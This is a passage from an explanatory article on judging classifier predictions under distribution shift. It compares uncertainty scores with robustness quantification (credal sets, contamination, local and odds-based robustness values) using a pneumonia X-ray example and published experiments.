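Many outcomes can be observed only once. Nobody can repeat a month, for example, to see whether a patient who died might have survived. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that it is inherent to the task, since single labels can't separate cases that the model treats alike.

A hospital can ask a second radiologist to read the same X-ray, but disagreement between radiologists is not the same as randomness in the disease. Suppose the image determines whether a patient has pneumonia, and each radiologist independently misreads 10% of images. They will disagree about 18% of patients, the same rate as if every patient had a 90% chance of illness and each label were an independent draw of the true outcome. The calculation gives a chance part of 0.09, even though all of it comes from labelling errors. This is not a problem for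 CIFAR-10H, where the aim is to predict people's answers, but for pneumonia it matters whether "label" means the disease or an opinion about it.

The labels also have to be independent. If the second radiologist copies the first one's report half the time, the rate of disagreement falls from 18% to 9%. The hospital would then mistake half of the uncertainty that comes from chance for uncertainty that more training data could reduce, and might pay for data that could not help.

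Different patients can serve as repeats if their recorded features are identical. Given those features, their outcomes are independent draws from the same P_test(c | f), which is why the 74 patients with the note were so informative. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) used such matching to test doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients to hospital. Among 3,617 patients, the researchers could form 1,000 pairs with identical recorded features. When they paired almost everyone, 265 of the 1,808 pairs didn't match exactly. Exact matches are common only when the record contains few details. A hospital could create more of them by ignoring some features, but it would then measure the uncertainty given the shorter record and treat any difference that the ignored features could have explained as chance.

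All these estimates describe the patients from whom the labels came. Suppose the model's error rate is 12% for nine months, then rises to 21% for the next three because nurses start using the portable machine differently. The average over the year's labels is 14.25%, well below the current rate. Using only the latest month's labels would reveal the change much sooner, but a margin of 0.05 would then require 738 new labels every month, or 8,856 a year. Next month's patients may still differ from this month's, so between rounds of labelling the hospital has to rely on an assumption about how far P_test has moved.

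## Can a prediction's reliability be assessed without estimating its uncertainty?

Since labels are slow to collect and go out of date, a hospital may want to judge predictions without them. In March 2025, Detavernier and De Bock proposed a method for this called robustness quantification. They calculate how much P_model would have to change to alter the predicted class, rather than estimating how far P_model is from P_test. They expect predictions that stay the same under large changes to be right more often. The calculation uses only the model, so it needs no data from the second hospital.

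"Robustness" has other meanings in machine learning. In research on adversarial robustness, for example, it usually refers to whether small changes to an X-ray can make a model misclassify it. Here, the changes are to the model's probabilities, not the X-ray.

### Sets of distributions

The method comes from credal classification, in which a classifier uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of distributions, so every mixture of two members is also a member. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that members of the set assign to it. If five models predict probabilities of pneumonia ranging from 0.88 to 0.92 for patients with the note about the portable machine, all mixtures of their predictions form a credal set whose lower probability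 is 0.88 and upper probability is 0.92.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes another way to build such a set, which is to start with many priors and apply Bayes' rule to each. The naive credal classifier does this for naive Bayes. In effect, it adds s imaginary patients to the training data and considers every way of assigning features to them. If 45 of 100 sick patients have the note and s is 2, the probability of the note given illness lies between 45/102 and 47/102, or from 0.44 to 0.46. The classifier combines such intervals and returns every class it can't rule out, so it may return both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

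Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning reliable classifiers from small or incomplete data sets*, found that returning several classes isolates the cases that are hard to classify. They explain in *JNCC2* (2008) that this happens when the training data are too uninformative to outweigh the choice of prior, or when missing values leave the answer open. Ordinary classifiers tend to do worse on the same cases. In *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012), one credal classifier returned two classes for the cases it found doubtful, and the true class was among them 95% of the time. (If there are only two possible classes, such a set can't be wrong, but it is also useless.)

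The answer depends on the size of the credal set, which someone has to choose by setting s. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) notes that s = 0 gives ordinary naive Bayes, while a very large s gives predictions that rule nothing out. A fixed s doesn't protect against distribution shift, because the intervals shrink as the training set grows. If 4,500 of 10,000 sick patients have the note, the interval with s = 2 is only 0.4499 to 0.4501, no matter how different the second hospital is.

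A developer also usually cannot check whether the credal set contains the true distribution. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) measures how often credal sets contain it, but uses data for which the true distributions are available.

Detavernier and De Bock start with a set that contains only P_model and enlarge it until some distribution in it no longer favours the predicted class. The size at which this happens is the prediction's robustness value, so they don't have to choose a size beforehand.

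### Contaminating the whole distribution

To enlarge the set, they mostly use ε-contamination, a standard idea in robust statistics. The set consists of all distributions of the form

(1 − ε) · P_model + ε · P*,

where P* can be any distribution. One can picture a hospital where a share ε of the patients comes from an unknown population and the rest are distributed as the model expects. At ε = 0, the set contains only P_model, and at ε = 1 it contains every possible distribution.

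If the contamination applies to the joint distribution of class and features, the robustness value has a simple formula. Let p₁ be the joint probability of the predicted class and the patient's features, p₂ the joint probability of the next most likely class and the same features, and D = p₁ − p₂.

1. To change the prediction with as little contamination as possible, P* has to put all its probability on the second class together with these features.
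2. The joint probability of the predicted class is then (1 − ε)p₁, and that of the second class is (1 − ε)p₂ + ε.
3. The two are equal when (1 − ε)D = ε, which gives ε = D/(1 + D).

Detavernier and De Bock call this the global robustness value. It can't exceed 0.5, because D is at most 1. In the first hospital, 9% of patients have the note and pneumonia, and 1% have the note but no pneumonia, so D is 0.08 and the value is 0.08/1.08, or 0.074.

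Suppose the note were ten times rarer, with joint probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001. The probability of pneumonia given the note would still be 0.9, so entropy and the other scores based on a single model's class probabilities would not change. The global value would fall to 0.008/1.008, or about 0.008. A population making up less than 1% of patients could reverse the prediction, because so few of the expected patients have the note.

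More generally, D equals P_model(f) times the difference between the two highest class probabilities, so the global value combines the model's confidence with the probability it assigns to the patient's features. This can help because a confident prediction about a rare kind of patient often rests on few training cases. But the global value can also be higher for a less reliable prediction. If half of all patients share some features and 55% of them are sick, D is 0.05 and the global value is 0.048. That is six times the value for the rarer note, although the prediction is wrong for 45% of these patients, compared with 10% of patients with the rarer note.

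### Contaminating the parts of naive Bayes

With many features, every combination of feature values is rare, so global robustness values become tiny. The local robustness value is based on more restricted changes to the model. A naive Bayes classifier calculates P(c, f) by multiplying the probability of the class by the probability of each feature given that class. The local method contaminates each of these distributions separately by the same ε, so every distribution in the resulting set is still a naive Bayes model.

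In the worst case, each probability p used for the predicted class falls to (1 − ε)p, and each one used for the rival class rises to (1 − ε)p + ε. Dividing by (1 − ε) and writing t = ε/(1 − ε), Detavernier and De Bock show that the prediction stops being robust when

(P(c) + t) · (P(f₁ | c) + t) · … · (P(f_N | c) + t) = P_model(ĉ, f),

where ĉ is the predicted class, c is the rival and N is the number of features. With several rivals, the one that reaches equality first determines the value. The left side rises with t, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

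In the first hospital, 80% of patients are healthy and 1.25% of healthy patients have the note. Solving (0.8 + t)(0.0125 + t) = 0.09 gives t = 0.0888 and a local value of about 0.082, which is close to the global value because there is only one feature.

Suppose the record also contains ten irrelevant yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no in both sick and healthy patients. They don't affect the probability of pneumonia, but they make every joint probability 1,024 times smaller. The global value falls from 0.074 to 0.00008, while the local value falls only from 0.082 to 0.037. This may be one reason local values have usually worked better on real datasets.

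### Models without a joint distribution

Most modern classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they calculate P(c | f) directly and have no joint distribution to contaminate. Lassance and De Bock extended the method to these models by using a different neighbourhood, based on odds. Their robustness value is

1 − P_model(second class | f) / P_model(predicted class | f).

For a patient with the note, this is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.889. The model gives odds of 9 to 1 for pneumonia, and the predicted class stays the same as long as the two distributions' odds between any two events differ by a factor of less than nine. The formula also works for continuous features, whereas global contamination usually gives a value of zero for them.

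With two classes, the formula reduces to 2 − 1/P_model(ĉ | f), which increases with the predicted probability. It therefore ranks patients in the same order as the simplest uncertainty score, one minus that probability. A hospital that switched from one to the other would send the same X-rays to its radiologists. Detavernier and De Bock acknowledged in March 2026 that a measure can have both an uncertainty and a robustness interpretation, and thought such a measure would be ideal because it captures both aspects, but a second interpretation doesn't improve a score's ranking.

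With more than two classes, ranking predictions by probability can give a different order from ranking them by robustness. Suppose one patient has three possible diagnoses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Another patient's most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.4, and ten others have 0.06 each. The first prediction has the higher probability, but its robustness value is only 0.2, compared with 0.85 for the second.

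Lassance and De Bock warn that their value may favour overconfident predictions, as many uncertainty scores do. They recommend calibrating the model first, but a hospital without labelled test data can calibrate it only for P_train.

### Does the task survive distribution shift?

Detavernier and De Bock argue that robustness quantification "does not break down" under distribution shift because it doesn't require P_test. This is true of the calculation, since the robustness value of 0.074 correctly describes P_model wherever the hospital uses the software. But the entropy of 0.469 bits also correctly describes P_model, and it fails under shift only when someone treats it as an estimate of the uncertainty in P_test. The robustness value has a similar problem when someone treats it as a sign that a prediction is reliable at the second hospital.

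Lassance and De Bock state that, for neighbourhoods defined by a distance, P_model and the true distribution predict the same class if the distance between them is less than the robustness value. The same guarantee holds for contamination if P_test lies in a neighbourhood smaller than that value. Without labelled data, however, the hospital doesn't know whether P_test lies in such a neighbourhood.

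The contamination needed to reach a given P_test is one minus the smallest ratio P_test(c, f)/P_model(c, f) over all combinations of class and features. The table shows this for several versions of the second hospital, assuming that only the patients with the note differ. The global value is 0.074 in every row.

| P_test(sick given f) | Contamination needed to reach P_test | Within the guarantee? | Is "sick" still the most likely class? | Wrong predictions for patients with the note |
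|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| 0.85 | 0.056 | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | No | Yes | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | No | Tied | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | No | No | 100% |

The hospitals with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0 are far outside the guarantee. The local method doesn't cover them either, since its value is 0.082 and they require local contamination of 0.306 and 1. A prediction can still be the best one when the guarantee doesn't cover it. At a true probability of 0.6, for example, "sick" is still the best prediction even though P_test is well outside the neighbourhood.

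Real shifts can be larger than any prediction's global value. In the X-ray collections that Zech and colleagues compared, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% from the NIH showed pneumonia. Contamination by ε can reduce any group's share by at most a fraction ε of that share. A model that had learned the Mount Sinai figure would therefore need contamination of at least 0.965 to reach the NIH figure. No prediction has a global value above 0.5, so the guarantee would have covered none of the model's predictions.

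Unlabelled X-rays can show that P_test is outside the neighbourhood but not that it is inside, as with other limits on a shift. In the earlier example, 23.125% of the second hospital's patients had the note, so the share without it fell from 90% to 76.875%. That drop alone requires contamination of at least 0.146, about twice the global value for patients with the note.

Even a prediction that is robust to the shift can be wrong by chance. Robustness guarantees that the predicted class is still the most probable under P_test, but the margin may be narrow. If contamination of just under 0.074 consists entirely of healthy patients with the note, only slightly more than half of all patients with the note are sick. The model still predicts the best class for them but is wrong almost half the time. Lassance and De Bock write that a robust prediction is reliable *if* the true distribution gives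 reliable predictions. Whether it does depends on the aleatoric uncertainty at the second hospital, which the robustness value doesn't measure.

The robustness value becomes informative if the hospital has a justified limit on the shift. If experts could guarantee that contamination was at most 0.05, every prediction with a global value above 0.05 would also be the most probable class under P_test. Prediction sets for bounded shift also depend on a limit from outside the data, but the robustness value has the advantage that the developer can calculate it once and leave the limit to each hospital.

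### Accuracy-rejection curves

A hospital without such a limit can still use robustness values to rank predictions. Researchers test a ranking with an accuracy-rejection curve. They reject predictions one at a time, starting with the one ranked least reliable, and plot the accuracy of the remaining predictions against the share rejected. The curve rises if wrong predictions tend to be rejected first.

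The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Suppose a model is wrong about one of four patients. If that patient is the first to be rejected, the accuracies after zero, one, two and three rejections are 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and the area is 0.94. If that patient is the last, the accuracies are 0.75, 0.67, 0.5 and 0, and the area is 0.48. Drawing the curve requires the true classes of the test cases, so a hospital without labels can't check the ranking on its own patients.

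Rankings with nearly the same area can still differ in ways that matter in practice. On a breast cancer dataset, Detavernier and De Bock found in December 2025 that one ranking had an area of 0.9978 and another 0.9968. But when each was used to reject the worst tenth of predictions, the better one left fewer than half as many errors.

### Experiments with artificial data

Detavernier and De Bock first compared robustness values with uncertainty scores in March 2025, using naive Bayes classifiers on artificial data with three classes and four features. They drew 1,000 test cases from a fixed test distribution, P_test, a naive Bayes distribution mixed with 30% random noise so that the classifier's assumption was false. To create a shift, they formed the training distribution, P_train, by mixing P_test with 0%, 20% or 40% of another random distribution. They used training sets of 25, 50 or 100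 cases and repeated each combination of size and shift 100 times.

With 100 training cases and no shift, the uncertainty scores and robustness values performed about equally well. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the curves for the uncertainty scores dropped, while those for both robustness values stayed relatively high and fell considerably only with the smallest training sets and the largest shift. The performance of the robustness values also varied less from one training set to the next.

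This shows that robustness values can help when a model has learned from few, noisy cases. However, the design may favour them, because P_train was a contaminated version of P_test, which is close to the kind of change that the values measure. The contamination was also random over all 216 combinations of class and features, whereas a hospital that uses its portable machine for a new purpose changes the diagnoses of one particular group.

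### Experiments on real datasets

A March 2026 study tested six uncertainty scores and two robustness values, one global and one local, on 14 public datasets of 148 to 3,000 cases. The classifiers were naive Bayes and generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one joint distribution. For the forests, the local robustness method contaminates the weights at the trees' branching points.

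In the standard setting, the models learned from the unchanged training data. In a harder setting, naive Bayes models learned from 50 cases, and each feature value in the training data had a 20% chance of being replaced by a different value chosen at random. The test data stayed clean. The results for the harder setting are averages over seven random samples.

The table shows the number of datasets on which each kind of measure had the largest area. The last column, calculated from the published areas, compares the local value with the total uncertainty score, which is the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction.

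| Setting | Local robustness best | Global robustness best | An uncertainty score best | Local value minus total score, average in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standard | 6 | 0 | 8 | −1.0 |
| Generative forests, standard | 7 | 0 | 7 | +1.7 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 cases, 20% corrupted | 9 | 1 | 4 | +0.8 |

For naive Bayes in the standard setting, local robustness ranked first more often than any other single measure. But at least one uncertainty score did better on eight of the 14 datasets, and the total score was slightly better on average. On some datasets local robustness did much worse, such as SPECT Heart, a heart disease diagnosis dataset, where its area was 0.892, compared with 0.951 for the aleatoric score. On some others it led only narrowly. On a dataset of 148 lymphography patients, its area was 0.951, compared with 0.949 for entropy, a difference that could easily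 be due to chance with only about 59 patients in the test set.

The harder setting gives better evidence for the method, because local robustness improved relative to its competitors, as Detavernier and De Bock had predicted. On one of the two student datasets, its advantage grew as they reduced the training data, and even more clearly as they increased the corruption. Uncertainty scores still performed better on four datasets, including SPECT Heart and the income-prediction dataset Adult. Detavernier and De Bock say researchers need to find out why and when robustness is useful.

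The global value was rarely competitive. On SPECT Heart, its area was only 0.574 in the standard setting. A plausible explanation is that, with 22 features, P_model(f) varies so much between patients that the ranking depends more on how common a patient's features are than on the model's confidence.

Corrupted features are also easier to detect than the shift in the hospital example. If the note were wrong in 20% of the first hospital's records, patients with the note would appear to have pneumonia 36% of the time instead of 90%. A model trained on these records would predict "healthy" for such patients and would usually be wrong at a hospital with clean records. But it would be less confident about them than about other patients, so even the simplest uncertainty score would flag them. In the hospitals with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0, the model is confident, so the score would not flag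 these patients.

### Combining the two rankings

Robustness and uncertainty might each catch errors that the other misses. In December 2025, Detavernier and De Bock found no clear winner between the two on 14 datasets and tried combining them. Each patient has a position in the uncertainty ranking and another in the robustness ranking, and the hybrid ranking sorts patients by

γ · (uncertainty position) + (1 − γ) · (robustness position).

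The weight γ is 1 for uncertainty alone and 0 for robustness alone. It was chosen separately for each dataset, using the training data. The hybrid was usually the best ranking or a close second. The exceptions were on a survey of older people's health and with the epistemic score, where it had no clear advantage over uncertainty alone.

They reported in March 2026 that an improved version, with a correction for overfitting to the choice of γ, won in most cases, but many of the cases counted as wins were ties. They tested two models and two robustness values on each of the 14 datasets, for 56 comparisons. The hybrid beat both of its components in 15, equalled the better one in 26 and did worse than the better one in 15. In all 26 ties, the chosen weight was 0 or 1, so the hybrid was the same as one of the original rankings.

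Automatically choosing the better ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that the two rankings contain complementary information. The best evidence that they do is that combining the aleatoric score with the global robustness value for naive Bayes beat either one alone on eight of 14 datasets. This makes sense because the aleatoric score measures how doubtful the models' predictions are, and the global value adds information about how common the features are.

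For the forests, the chosen weights were nearly always 0 or 1, even when an intermediate weight would have worked better on the test data. Detavernier and De Bock suspect overfitting. The problem could get worse under distribution shift, since a weight that suits the first hospital may not suit the second. Detavernier and De Bock tested the hybrids only in the standard setting.

### Other neighbourhoods

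*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) showed how to calculate local values for neighbourhoods based on total variation distance and chi-squared divergence, in addition to contamination.

The numbers depend on this choice. With total variation, each probability in the naive Bayes model can rise or fall by at most δ. The prediction for patients with the note changes when

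(0.2 − δ)(0.45 − δ) = (0.8 + δ)(0.0125 + δ),

which gives a robustness value of 0.055. The hospitals with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0 are at distances of 0.138 and 0.45. They are again outside the guarantee, but not by as large a factor as with contamination.

The experiments, each repeated ten times, tested the three values on 11 datasets without distribution shift. The table shows the average accuracy of generative forests at different rejection rates.

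| Share of predictions rejected | Robustness (total variation) | Ensemble's epistemic score | One minus predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| 25% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 84.2% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 91.7% | 81.4% |

In the last column, the forests were often wrong when they were most confident, so accuracy fell as the hospital or other user rejected more of the doubtful predictions. Robustness values avoided this problem without extra models. The epistemic score did better at the highest rejection rate, but it required training ten more forests, which can take a lot of computation or be impossible.

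For naive Bayes, the differences were much smaller. The chi-squared value had the largest average area, at 0.884, followed closely by the total uncertainty score, at 0.882. The total score had the highest average accuracy when only 10% or 25% of predictions were rejected. Detavernier and De Bock did not name a best measure because the ranking depended on the model, the rejection rate and the way of measuring performance. They concluded only that robustness values are competitive, which the results support.

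### Choosing between classifiers

Lassance and De Bock tested their odds-based value on 15 datasets, the largest with 45,312 cases. In the examples they show, accuracy rose as they rejected the least robust predictions of random forests, generative forests and two kinds of boosted trees. Their value ranked the predictions of generative forests better than the local contamination value did. This contrasts with the earlier finding that local values can beat global ones.

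They also used robustness to choose between classifiers. For each new case, their method normally uses the model that was most accurate on held-out data. It switches to the second-best model if that model's prediction is sufficiently more robust. On 11 of 15 datasets, one version of this rule was more accurate than always using the best single model. When they randomly changed 5% of the training and validation labels, it was more accurate on 12. The other selection methods beat the single model on at most 10 datasets without corrupted labels and 7 with them. The gains were small, never more than 0.3 percentage points in either setting.

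### Artificial shifts and real ones

In all of these experiments, the researchers created any distribution shift themselves, by mixing in random distributions or corrupting features or labels. No experiment trained a model at one institution and tested it at another. The models were also small by current standards, and none classified images. Detavernier and De Bock suggest image classification as a promising next step because shifts are common in that field.

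The portable X-ray example shows how a different kind of shift could produce either result. Patients without the note have a global robustness value of 0.405 and a local value of 0.347, so both methods rank them as more reliable than patients with the note. If the software decides only the most robust tenth of cases, those will be patients without the note, and 87.8% of the predictions will be right in each of the three hospitals. If it selects cases by the model's confidence instead, 90%, 50% and 0% of the predictions will be right, respectively.

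Robustness does better here only because the group whose diagnoses changed is rare, as with an ensemble's epistemic score. If instead 60% of the patients without the note had pneumonia at the second hospital, the model would correctly diagnose only 40% of the cases that the robustness ranking assigned to it.
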